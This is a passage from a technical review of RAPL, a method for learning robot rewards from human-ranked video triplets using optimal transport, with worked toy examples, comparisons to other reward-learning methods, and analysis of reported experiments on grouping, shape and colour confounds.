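Tian and colleagues suggest cosine distance as the cost, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths. This example uses a plain difference instead because it is easier to follow by hand. Suppose each video has two frames and the encoder turns each frame into one number, a position. The expert's and the preferred video's frames are both at 0 and 1, and the disliked video's are at 0 and 3. The RAPL papers contain no calculation like this one. The numbers are invented, and the conclusions come from analyzing the papers' formulas.

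The distance between the expert's video and the preferred one is 0. The disliked video can be matched one-to-one with the expert's in two ways. Matching 0 to 0 and 1 to 3 gives an average distance of $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$, while matching 0 to 3 and 1 to 0 gives $(3 + 1)/2 = 2$. The distance between the two videos is the smaller average, 1. With distances of 0 and 1, the model gives the user's ranking a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$.

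When two videos have the same number of frames, some one-to-one matching is always among the cheapest plans, as Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain. But trying them all is hopeless, since 70 frames already allow more than $10^{100}$ matchings. RAPL solves an easier problem that subtracts an entropy term from the cost:

$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{t,t'} c\big(\phi(o_i^t), \phi(o_j^{t'})\big)\, \mu_{t,t'} - \epsilon \mathcal{H}(\mu).$$

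The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ is larger when the plan spreads weight more evenly. With the entropy term, the problem has a single solution, which the Sinkhorn algorithm finds. The algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-c/\epsilon}$, rescales each row to add up to $1/T$, does the same for each column, and repeats until all rows and columns have that sum. The resulting distance changes smoothly as the frame embeddings change, so gradient descent can use it to train the encoder.

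The drawback is that the matching becomes blurred. With $\epsilon = 1$ in the two-frame example, each frame sends 73% of its weight to its proper partner and 27% to the other frame. The preferred video's distance from the expert's rises from 0 to 0.27, even though the two videos are identical, and the disliked video's distance rises from 1 to 1.27. The difference is still 1, so the probability does not change in this example. A very small $\epsilon$ gives back the exact matching, and a very large one spreads each frame's weight evenly over the other video.

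The extended RAPL paper puts a minus sign in front of the sum in its distance formula. With that sign, the two distances in the example become 0 and −1, and the probability of the user's ranking falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Training would then pull the disliked video towards the expert's. The paper describes $c$ as a cost and minimises it to find the plan, so the distance has to be the positive cost, as it is here.

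The plan also ignores time, which matters more in practice. The expert's video played backwards is at distance 0 from the original. A preference about the order of events can affect the distance only if individual frames show it. The preference for grouping does affect it, because a robot that moves the prisms one at a time produces frames with the prisms far apart. A preference for wiping the table before putting plates on it might too, if a dirty patch is visible. A preference for approaching an object slowly would be harder to capture, since speed does not show in a still image.

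### What training does to colour

To see how the encoder could learn to ignore a nuisance feature, give each frame a second number for colour, and let the cost be the sum of the differences in position and colour. The expert's video and the disliked one have colour 0, while the preferred video has colour 2. The distance to the preferred video is now 2 and the distance to the disliked one is still 1. The probability of the user's ranking falls to 0.27, so training has a reason to change the encoder. The table shows what happens if it multiplies the colour number by a smaller and smaller weight:

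| Colour weight | Distance to preferred video | Distance to disliked video | Probability of the user's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

Training can also raise the weight on position, which moves the disliked video further away. For this triplet, gradient descent lowers the colour weight by 2 for every 1 it adds to the position weight. If both start at 1, the colour weight reaches 0 when the position weight is 1.5, and the probability is then 0.82.

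Real triplets would not all follow this pattern. Suppose there are two colours and each video gets one at random. In a quarter of triplets, only the preferred video differs in colour from the anchor, so colour gets in the way and these triplets push the colour weight down. In another quarter, only the disliked video differs, so colour happens to help and these triplets push the weight up. In the remaining half, colour adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out. The probability is 0.27 when colour gets in the way and 0.95 when it helps, so the first case leaves a much larger error to correct. With the usual logarithmic objective, the downward push is about fifteen times as strong, and the two pushes balance only when the colour weight is 0.

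None of this happens if colour never varies in the triplets, because the colour weight has no effect on any distance and training leaves it at its starting value. Confounded data are worse. If the expert's and the preferred video are always red and the disliked one is always blue, colour adds to the distance that training increases. Starting from weights of 1, the distance to the disliked video is $1 + 2 = 3$, and gradient descent raises the colour weight twice as fast as the position weight. When the distance reaches 5, the position weight is 1.4 and the colour weight is 1.8, so colour accounts for 3.6 of the 5.

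In a colour-swapped test, a good blue run would then be 3.6 from the red expert video, while a bad red run would be only 1.4 away. RAPL therefore has the same difficulty as the reward model for the two boxes. Learning distances instead of rewards does not make up for the missing comparison between a good blue run and a bad red one.

### The reward for a new run

Once the encoder is fixed, the reward for frame $t$ of the robot's run is minus the cost of matching that frame to the expert video $o_+$:

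$$r(o_R^t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T} c\big(\phi_R(o_R^t), \phi_R(o_+^{t'})\big)\, \mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

The frame rewards add up to minus the distance between the two videos. In the example without colour, the disliked run earns 0 for its first frame and −1 for its second. Rewarding each frame gives the robot more guidance than a single score for the whole run, because it shows where the run went wrong.

The same image can earn different rewards in different runs, because the plan depends on all the frames. A frame at position 1 earns 0 in a run that goes from 0 to 1. In a run that stays at 1, the plan has to match one of the two frames to the expert's starting frame, so the run earns −0.5 in total. A robot therefore cannot collect full reward by jumping to the final scene and waiting there.

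In the simulated experiments, the program had ten expert demonstrations and matched each run to the closest one. This gives some protection if training left colour in the encoder. Suppose the colour weight is still 1 and the only demonstration is red. A good run with colour 2 scores −2, which is worse than a bad red run at −1. If there is also a demonstration in that colour, the good run matches it exactly and scores 0. But ten demonstrations can't cover every colour combination, because six objects in three colours allow 729. The demonstrations are also extra information that direct reward prediction doesn't get, since it has only the rankings, and any comparison between the two methods should account for this.

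### What the linear layer can change

Tian and colleagues use the user's rankings to train only the last layer of their encoder, a new linear layer with 32 outputs. The rest of the encoder, called the backbone, is a ResNet-18 that keeps the weights it learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The backbone summarises an image in 512 numbers, and the new layer computes 32 weighted sums of them, which takes 16,384 weights. RAPL can therefore select and combine the backbone's existing features, but it cannot create new ones. Suppose one of the 512 numbers responds to rectangular shape plus redness, and another responds to redness alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves shape. Without the second number, no weighting could separate shape from redness, however many triplets the user ranked. Grouping also depends on where the objects are. Because the 512 numbers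 are averages over the whole image, the new layer receives this information only if the backbone's features encode it.

Learning a linear layer from rankings is close to an older problem. If $f$ and $f'$ are the backbone's outputs for two images and $W$ is the matrix of weights, the squared straight-line distance between the embeddings is

$$\lVert W f - W f' \rVert^2 = (f - f')^\top W^\top W (f - f').$$

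Statisticians call this a Mahalanobis distance. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, learn such a distance together with a user's "ideal point", the combination of features the user would like best.

According to *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024), recovering an unrestricted distance and one user's ideal point in $d$ dimensions requires at least $d(d+1)/2 + d$ exact measurements. For 512 dimensions that is 131,840, and a ranking provides much less information than an exact measurement. RAPL's layer has fewer free values because it outputs only 32 numbers, but it still has over a hundred times as many weights as there are triplets, so the rankings leave most of the weights undetermined. RAPL can still work if the videos of a task vary in only a few directions and the rankings cover those, but any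 direction the rankings miss keeps its initial weight.

Pooling data from many users would reduce the number of comparisons needed from each. *One for All* (2022) shows that this number grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$ when all users share one distance and differ only in their ideal points. However, the result doesn't cover the person who stacks plates by colour and the person who doesn't care about colour, because their distances differ.

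### Other ways to train the encoder

Direct reward prediction is the standard pipeline, in which a network learns the scalar reward itself. In the RAPL papers, it uses the same backbone and the same 150 triplets as RAPL, and training likewise changes only the last layer. The learned scalar can grow without limit, as it did for the spinning Reacher arm, whereas RAPL's reward has a maximum of 0, which the robot reaches by matching the demonstration. Even if the encoder wrongly gives weight to redness, a scene redder than the demonstration scores lower, so the robot gains nothing by pushing redness to an extreme. Tian and colleagues argue that this fixed form lets the method learn more from each ranking, and their simulated robots did need fewer rankings.

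Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, also tried defining the reward as minus the squared distance to a goal embedding and fitting the encoder directly to pairwise preferences. They point out that the encoder can learn to add the goal to its output, which cancels the goal in the distance. The method is then ordinary reward prediction with a reward that cannot be positive, and in their experiments it performed almost identically to ordinary reward prediction. RAPL avoids this because the triplets shape the distance between videos before any demonstration enters the reward.

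Temporal cycle-consistency needs no judgements from people at all. Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning*, start from several videos of the same action, such as pouring a drink. For a frame $u$ in one video, the program finds the most similar frame in a second video, then goes back and finds the frame in the first video most similar to that one. The encoder should make this round trip end where it began. To make the search trainable, the program replaces the single nearest frame with an average of all the frames $v_j$, weighted by

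$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\lVert u - v_j \rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert u - v_k \rVert^2}},$$

and penalises the round trip according to how far away in time it lands.

This teaches the encoder which stage of the task each frame shows. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) then averages the embeddings of the demonstrations' last frames and defines the reward for each new frame as its negative squared distance from that average. This reward measures progress towards the goal, so it rises when a robot pushes one prism to the goal while the other waits, even though this user wanted both to move together.

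A colour that stays constant within each video does not affect the weights $\alpha_j$. If the second video differs from the first by the same colour offset in every frame, the exponentials in the numerator and denominator all contain the same extra factor, which cancels. It also cancels in the step back to the first video. Cycle-consistency therefore does not penalise keeping such a colour in the representation, whether or not the user cares about it.

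Masked pretraining hides large parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in. To restore the hidden half of a red prism, the network has to represent that the prism is red, whether or not the user cares about colour. The training does not prioritise what the user cares about over other visible details. Tian and colleagues suspect that this is why an encoder trained this way worked badly with the same optimal-transport reward.

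Bisimulation comes closest to the two conditions for a good reward, because it merges scenes that lead to the same rewards. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$ approaches

$$|r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i), \hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big),$$

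where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards in the two states, $W_2$ is an optimal-transport distance between the predicted next states after actions $a_i$ and $a_j$, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Two tabletop scenes that differ only in colour have the same reward, and the same actions lead to the same results, so their distance is 0. In the authors' experiments this made agents much less sensitive to moving videos in the background.

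But the formula needs the reward of every frame, which is what preference learning is meant to find. Using a learned reward would bring back the original problem. If that reward were higher for red, scenes that differed only in colour would have different rewards, and the encoder would learn to represent them differently.

### Equally good for different reasons

RAPL treats a ranking by quality as evidence about similarity. This can fail, as three still scenes from the tabletop task show. In the first, the prisms are together at a distance of 0.60 from the goal. In the second, one prism is at the goal and the other is 0.305 away. In the third, the prisms are together again, at a distance of 0.62. No cube has moved. If the gap between touching prisms counts as zero, the true rewards are −0.60, −0.61 and −0.62, so the user ranks the scenes in that order. RAPL then treats the first scene as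 more similar to the second than to the third, even though the prisms are together in both the first and the third and their distances from the goal differ by only 0.02.

Most people would say the opposite, because the first and third scenes look nearly the same, while the second fell short for a different reason, that its prisms are apart. If small movements change an encoder's embeddings only slightly, it will put the first and third scenes very close together, and to satisfy the ranking it has to put the second even closer. An encoder that satisfied every ranking of this kind would give equally good videos nearly the same embedding, even if their merits and faults differed. Its distances would then reflect little beyond the user's total reward, so RAPL would have learned a reward indirectly.

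For training a robot on this one task, giving equally good videos the same representation does no harm. But a linear layer on a fixed backbone may be unable to do this, in which case such triplets pull it away from a good solution without any benefit. If the videos' representations stay apart, a good run that differs from the demonstrations in a way the user would accept will score too low. This matters less with ten demonstrations to choose from, provided they include the different ways of doing the task well.

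The ideal-point model of Xu and Davenport makes the weaker assumption that a user likes an item better the closer it is to the ideal. Two items can be equally close to the ideal but lie on opposite sides of it. RAPL's rule would need only this assumption if its anchor were always an ideal video. But Tian and colleagues draw triplets at random from a set whose rewards are spread roughly evenly from low to high. The best of three such videos falls in the top tenth of the range only 27% of the time, and in one triplet out of eight all three come from the lower half. Using expert demonstrations as anchors would bring the training closer to the weaker assumption and match how the final reward uses the distances. Another option is to ask people directly which videos are alike.

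An outside experiment gives some reason for caution about learning from ranked triplets. Mattson and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional simulator in which agents with four different bodies push three blocks into a goal zone. They ranked mixed-quality runs by three of the bodies according to the true reward, trained an encoder on the ranked triplets, and used it to reward the fourth body. On 400 new runs, this reward put 67% of pairs in the right order, compared with 85% for direct reward prediction. Agents trained on it also did poorly. The triplet method was trained on 4,000 batches of 32 triplets, while direct prediction was trained on 5,000 comparisons.

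Unlike RAPL, the experiment used straight-line distance instead of optimal transport and rewarded closeness to an average goal image instead of matching a whole video. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the distance or the mixed-quality data may explain the result. Mixed quality alone seems unlikely to explain it, since the videos in the RAPL experiments also ranged from bad to good, although each set showed only one kind of robot. Their printed formula also compares the middle video's distance from the best with its distance from the worst, whereas RAPL measures both distances from the best. That may be a misprint, because their text calls the best video the anchor, but if they trained with the formula as printed, they tested a different rule from RAPL's.

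## What the RAPL experiments show about grouping, shape and colour

Tian and colleagues report much better results with ranked triplets than Mattson and colleagues did. They tested RAPL first on flat, drawn shapes, then on a simulated robot arm and finally on a real one. Only the tabletop task with prisms and cubes deliberately includes a colour that the user doesn't care about, so it is the most direct test of whether RAPL can separate a preference from appearance. The other tasks help identify where RAPL's advantage comes from.

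In all the simulated experiments, a formula stands in for the user and ranks 150 triplets of videos without error. RAPL and direct reward prediction learn from the same triplets, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on each learned reward. The policy receives the true state, a list of positions and distances, instead of camera images, so differences in success should come from the reward and not from the policy's vision. A run counts as a success if the robot finishes the task with a high score under the simulated user's formula.

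### Avoiding and grouping with drawn shapes

X-Magical is the two-dimensional simulator that Mattson and colleagues also used, and its agents are sticks of different lengths and a gripper. In the avoiding task, the user wants the agent and the object to stay out of a forbidden area on the way to the goal. The user's reward is

$$r^* = -d_{\text{goal}} - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[d_{\text{zone}} < d_{\text{safe}}],$$

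where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from the goal and $d_{\text{zone}}$ is its distance from the forbidden area. The second term subtracts 2 whenever the object is closer to that area than a safety distance allows. In the grouping task, the user wants two objects to travel to the goal together.

Agents trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding and 60% at grouping, averaged over five random seeds, close to the rates with the true reward. The temporal cycle-consistency reward, learned from 500 demonstrations, gave high scores to videos in which the object made progress but broke the user's rule. Direct reward prediction made smaller mistakes of this kind. Tian and colleagues call it a competitive baseline in this simulator, although RAPL did better at grouping.

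When Tian and colleagues removed the grouping term from the user's reward, the case that suits cycle-consistency best, RAPL with 150 rankings matched the final success rate of cycle-consistency with 500 demonstrations.

One result is almost too good. In the avoiding task, RAPL's agents reached 70% success after 10 epochs of training, while agents trained on the true reward needed 100. A perfect copy of the user's reward could not have produced such a difference, so RAPL's reward must contain some extra help. The likeliest source is the ten expert demonstrations, which show a safe route to the goal, whereas the formula gives only a distance and a penalty. Mattson and colleagues saw a similar effect with XIRL, whose reward came from successful demonstrations and trained better agents than the true reward did. (Their true reward was less informative, since it rose only when a block entered the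 goal zone.)

### Grouping with a simulated arm

The next task tests the grouping preference in a physics simulator, where a Franka robot arm has to push two objects to a goal region together. RAPL's reward led to about 70% success, roughly the same as the true reward. No other learned reward led to much more than 10% success in the same number of epochs.

Several baselines use the same optimal-transport reward as RAPL but a different encoder. MVP was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and a second version was trained further on images from the task. R3M was trained on first-person videos and their descriptions. The most informative baseline is the ImageNet encoder, because RAPL starts from the same network. Both match the robot's run to the same expert demonstrations, but only RAPL has a final layer trained on the user's rankings.

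Tian and colleagues also compared the rewards directly, using Spearman's rank correlation. For each of 100 videos, they measured how closely the learned reward and the true reward agreed on the order of the video's moments from lowest to highest reward, then averaged the results. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, prisms and cubes | Kuka, grouping |
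|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MVP with optimal transport | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP with extra training on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet with optimal transport | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M with optimal transport | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The rise from −0.09 to 0.59 between the ImageNet encoder and RAPL is good evidence that the rankings matter, because expert demonstrations and optimal transport were not enough by themselves. The comparison with direct reward prediction is weaker evidence, because that method had the rankings but not the demonstrations. A fairer test would also give it pairs in which an expert demonstration is ranked above an ordinary video. Ten demonstrations and 100 ordinary videos would supply 1,000 such pairs without asking the user more questions.

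Tian and colleagues plotted both the learned reward and the true success rate of the policy trained with direct prediction. After 350 epochs, the learned reward was high but the success rate was still near zero, so poor policy training did not cause the failure. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern with the spinning Reacher arm, but here the reward works from images.

RAPL also worked with less feedback, though its success rate fell from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct prediction improved only slightly when it received 300 rankings, and the authors report that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75%" with half the data. Since RAPL's success rate was about 70%, this must be a relative figure. It could mean that direct prediction succeeded about 18% of the time (75% below RAPL) or about 40% (RAPL is 75% higher). The lower figure is more consistent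 with the slight improvement reported.

These counts may be optimistic for a real user. The experiments used videos chosen so that their true rewards were spread almost evenly from low to high, which requires knowing the true reward in advance. A robot just starting to learn would mostly produce bad attempts, and rankings among those may reveal less about what a good attempt looks like.

### Prisms, cubes and irrelevant colours

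The papers' clutter task, a tabletop with two rectangular prisms and four cubes, tests grouping and shape together. Its reward formula subtracts the distance between the farther prism and the goal, the gap between the prisms, and a tenth of the cubes' total movement. The table applies the formula to invented scenes in which the prisms start next to each other, 0.5 from the goal. The gap between touching prisms counts as zero.

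| Scene | Farther prism | Gap | Cubes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One prism at the goal, the other still at the start | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Two cubes at the goal, each moved by 0.5, prisms at the start | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Both prisms at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pushing the prisms one at a time lowers the reward from −0.5 to −1.0 before it rises to 0, while pushing them together raises it steadily. Both methods end with the same scene, so a reward model that used only the final image could not learn the grouping preference.

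The penalty for moving cubes is small, so shape matters mainly because the first two parts count only the prisms. A reward model that couldn't tell the shapes apart might treat two cubes at the goal as a complete success and score that scene 0 instead of −0.6.

The task is also physically harder than the earlier ones. The gripper's fingers can't push a prism steadily, so the arm has to grasp one prism and use it to push the other. In the paper's example of a bad run, the arm fails to grasp a prism. A low success rate can therefore result from clumsy handling as well as from a mistake about shape or colour.

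RAPL's reward led to about 65% success, again close to the success rate with the true reward, and the baselines again stayed at or below about 10%. The rank correlation with the true reward was 0.61 for RAPL and 0.26 for direct prediction. If both sets of rewards followed a normal distribution, RAPL would have put about 72% of pairs of frames in the right order and direct prediction about 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

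RAPL learned a useful reward for grouping and shape in a scene with several irrelevant colours. It is less clear how well it learned to ignore colour. Between the simpler grouping task and the clutter task, direct prediction's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.26, while RAPL's stayed about the same. The colours may have misled only direct prediction, but the clutter task also added four objects, a shape preference and a difficult grasp. Repeating the clutter task with all six objects in one colour would have shown how much of the drop was due to colour.

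Whether RAPL could learn to ignore colour depends on how the colours vary between videos, which the papers do not specify. If each video had new colours at random, the triplets would contain evidence that colour doesn't matter, and training should reduce its weight in RAPL's distance. If the prisms were always green and red, as in the paper's picture of a good run, the rankings would contain no evidence of how the user would judge prisms in other colours. The encoder might then recognise the prisms partly by colour without reducing the success rate.

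The rank correlation is not a strict test of colour either. Suppose a learned reward equalled the true reward plus 2 whenever the prisms were red. Objects don't change colour during a video, so the bonus would be the same in every frame and the correlation would still be 1. But comparisons between a red run and a green one would be badly wrong. The correlation would reveal a colour effect only if the effect changed the order of frames within a video, for example by rewarding progress with a red cube.

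Even the success rate can fail to reveal a colour effect, because the policy's 34 inputs don't include colour. If colours changed at random from run to run, the policy could not tell which object was red, so it could not learn to pursue red objects even if the reward favoured them. The colour effect would mostly add noise to the reward, whereas a policy that used camera images could learn to exploit it. Giving the policy the true state is a reasonable way to compare rewards on equal terms, but it removes one of the main ways a colour shortcut could harm the policy's behaviour.

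### What the heat maps can establish

Tian and colleagues also looked inside the encoders with what they call attention maps, images in which bright patches mark the places that contribute most to the embedding. Their method uses the fact that the last steps of the encoder are an average and a linear layer. The network produces a vector $f_i$ of 512 numbers at each of $N$ positions on a coarse grid over the image. It averages these vectors and multiplies the result by the matrix $W$, but it could equally well multiply first and average afterwards:

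$$W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W f_i.$$

On the right-hand side, $W f_i$ is position $i$'s contribution to the 32 numbers of the embedding. The authors average the 32 numbers in $W f_i$ and display the result as brightness.

RAPL's maps are bright mostly on the objects, the place where the arm touches them and the goal region. With 150 rankings, the map for direct reward prediction is bright on the robot arm and the background. With 300, it shifts slightly towards the objects but stays bright on the arm. This fits the other results and suggests that direct prediction may have failed partly because it relied on parts of the image that happened to correlate with good runs.

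But a heat map shows only which part of the image the encoder responds to. A bright patch on a green prism would look much the same whether the encoder was responding to the prism's shape, colour or position. The maps therefore give almost no evidence about whether shape or colour drives the response, since both belong to the same pixels.

The averaging can also hide important areas. A patch that added 5 to one number in the embedding and subtracted 5 from another would average out to zero and look unimportant. Conversely, a bright patch may have little effect on the reward if its contribution is nearly the same in every frame. A more direct test would change only the colour of the prisms in an image and measure how much the reward changes. A similar test for shape would replace a prism with a cube. Neither RAPL paper reports either test.

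### The same preference with a different robot

Changing the robot partly tests whether the rewards ignore another nuisance feature, the robot's own appearance. Tian and colleagues trained RAPL and direct prediction on videos of the Franka arm, then used the rewards to train a Kuka arm, which looks different, on the grouping task. The rank correlation was 0.47 for RAPL and 0.31 for direct prediction. RAPL's policy again performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, while the baselines almost never succeeded.

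In X-Magical, the training videos showed a short stick, and the new agents were a gripper for the avoiding task and a medium-length stick for the grouping task. The medium stick succeeded about 80% of the time, and the short one 60%. A longer stick can keep two objects together more easily, so it should do better if the reward describes the task rather than the short stick's way of doing it.

This is useful evidence, since people may well rank videos of one robot and then buy another, but it doesn't prove that the encoder ignores what the robot looks like. If the Kuka's appearance added the same amount to the distance between any of its frames and any Franka frame, the best matching would stay the same and every frame's reward would fall equally. This would change neither the order of the frames by reward nor the best policy for a task of fixed length. Optimal transport can therefore tolerate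 a constant difference in appearance that the encoder still represents. It would not protect in the same way against a colour that makes the robot choose the wrong object.

### Twenty rankings from a real user

The second RAPL paper adds experiments with a physical Franka arm and real human rankings. The user wanted the arm to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to lift a bag of chips by its edges without crushing them, and to pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl.

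There was no simulator in which the robot could practise, so the procedure was different:

1. For each task, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing it, and trained a policy to imitate them. This policy worked from camera images and produced undesirable behaviour as well as good behaviour.
2. The user ranked videos of the policy in action, giving 20 rankings, and RAPL learned a reward from them.
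3. The learned reward then ranked further behaviour automatically, which produced 200 synthetic rankings.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred actions more likely and rejected ones less likely without reinforcement learning, used these rankings to adjust the policy.

For comparison, Tian and colleagues adjusted the policy with 100 rankings that they had labelled by hand, and with synthetic rankings from other learned rewards. Each policy then faced 15 different arrangements of each task. It generated 100 possible motions, a program reduced these to four main types, and the robot carried out the likeliest type. The user judged the behaviour good or bad. The scores are the share of good behaviour, and the last column is their mean:

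| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chip bag | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Manual labels, 100 rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct prediction, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct prediction, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Cycle-consistency with optimal transport | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
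| R3M with optimal transport | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| MVP with optimal transport | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

RAPL matched manual labelling on average with a fifth of the human rankings. It did slightly better on the cup and the chip bag but worse on the fork, at 0.5 against 0.7, possibly because a gentle placement differs from a drop partly in speed, which RAPL's frame-by-frame matching can't measure directly. The gap could also be chance. With 15 trials, a score of 0.5 or 0.7 has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.13, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two policies on a single task is weak evidence that one is better. The policy trained on RAPL's output also received 200 rankings, against 100 for the one trained on manual labels, because the learned reward could produce them without further work from the user.

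There is much stronger evidence of an advantage over direct prediction with the same 20 rankings. If we treat the 45 trials per method as independent, the difference between 0.67 and 0.27 is about four standard errors. The difference from direct prediction with 60 rankings is less than two standard errors, so that advantage is less certain. The smaller difference suggests that direct prediction catches up as feedback increases, at least on the cup.

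These results address two weaknesses of the simulations, since a person supplied the rankings and the policy used camera images. The videos also came from the policy's own behaviour rather than from a set with evenly spread rewards. However, the preferences were about where the gripper touches an object and how it puts the object down, and no condition changed the colour of the cup, fork or bag. The experiment shows that a few rankings can teach RAPL what a real user wants, but it adds little evidence on whether RAPL can distinguish what the user wants from a colour correlated with it.

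### Confounded colours and outside tests

None of these tests uses confounded data. Such a test could make the prisms red in every good training video and the cubes red in every bad one, then swap the colours for testing. The analysis of RAPL's distance gives no reason to expect RAPL to succeed, because the training objective would favour giving colour more weight. At best, the clutter task shows that RAPL tolerates colours that vary independently of the user's preference. Hwang and colleagues ran a colour-swapped test on other methods but not on RAPL.

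In the closest outside test, by Mattson and colleagues, a version of the triplet method performed worse than direct prediction even on bodies that appeared in the training videos, so poor transfer to a new body can't explain the result. For the short stick, the triplet method put 55% of pairs of runs in the right order, barely better than guessing, while direct prediction got 84% right. Because the test used a different distance and reward from RAPL's, the result is a reason for caution about triplets rather than a failed replication of RAPL as a whole.

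They also give a reason not to rely too heavily on reward correlations. A simple classifier that recognised goal images ordered 76% of pairs correctly, compared with 71% for a method that sorted videos into quality groups before training on them, but the second method produced much better policies. In the RAPL experiments, however, the same method has both the higher correlations and the higher success rates, which is more convincing than either result alone.

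In later work, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also learn from very few comparisons, but they leave the encoder unchanged. A pretrained video network turns each clip into one vector, and optimal transport matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones. An unlabelled pair that resembles a labelled pair receives the same preference. On four simulated manipulation tasks with ten labelled pairs each, this raised average success from 31.0% to 67.6%.

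Luu and colleagues compared their method with eight other preference-learning methods but not with RAPL, and they used different tasks, so the success rates do not show whether it is better than RAPL. Their result raises the possibility that a good video encoder could save some of the feedback that RAPL saves by adapting an image encoder to the user. A video encoder can also represent motion, which RAPL misses because it matches separate frames.

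Their test of visual robustness has much the same limit as the clutter task. They changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled clips but not in the labelled ones. Average success on two tasks was 77.6% without changes and between 73.6% and 81.6% with them. But the changes were unrelated to which clip was better, so relying on them would not have helped to predict the preferences.

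## Asking people which feature mattered, and why

If every large box in the videos is red, a person's votes cannot show whether they were based on size or colour. The person may well know, so several methods collect more than a vote. The extra input ranges from responses that need no words to a sentence of explanation in the most demanding method.

### Likeness and browsing

RAPL infers from a ranking which videos a person would find alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask directly. They show a person three robot trajectories, and the person picks the two that are most similar. If $p$ and $q$ are the similar pair and $n$ is the odd one out, the encoder's penalty is

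$$\max\big(d(p,q) - d(p,n) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(q,p) - d(q,n) + \alpha,\ 0\big),$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings. The penalty disappears once $n$ is farther from both $p$ and $q$ than they are from each other, by at least the margin $\alpha$.

This avoids the problem RAPL has with videos that are equally good for different reasons, because a person can call two runs different without preferring either. It also lets people with opposite preferences share one encoder, but that encoder has to keep every feature that any of them cares about. If one person sorts plates by colour, the encoder has to keep colour, and only comparisons can show whether colour matters to the next person.

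In a simulated arm task with 2,037 input numbers and four features that mattered, 1,000 similarity answers gave a better basis for learning new preferences than 1,000 ordinary comparisons. With only 100 answers, rewards built on the resulting encoder did no better than chance. An untrained network with random weights often beat encoders trained on comparisons. Bobu and colleagues suggest this was because the comparisons had taught those encoders features that merely correlated with the preferences.

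The researchers also collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten people about a task with two features, the arm's height above a table and its distance from a laptop. The resulting encoder predicted those features twice as well as an untrained one, but it helped preference learning much less than in simulation. Some participants struggled when both features changed at once. The researchers had told participants which two features to think about, so the study provides little evidence about what people notice unprompted.

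Similarity questions also fail when the data are confounded. Given two large red boxes and a small blue one, a person will single out the blue box whether they care about size or colour. A useful triplet would be a large red box, a large blue one and a small red one, but it needs the same missing box as before.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) presents CLEA, a method that learns from people's browsing instead of asking them questions. In the study, 25 people designed signals for a small household robot that searches for lost items, choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The program recorded which options each person tried on the robot and which they ignored. It then trained an encoder to place two tried options closer together than a tried one and an ignored one. People produced this data as a by-product of browsing,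 at about 9 seconds per action, compared with 27 seconds for each answer to a question.

A second group of 42 people then ranked signals. Encoders trained with CLEA, alone or combined with another method, gave the best linear reward models in 13 of 15 comparisons across kinds of signal and embedding sizes. However, browsing gives even less information than a vote about why someone liked an option. Dennler and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for people who already know the robot and have no reason to explore.

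### Naming the feature

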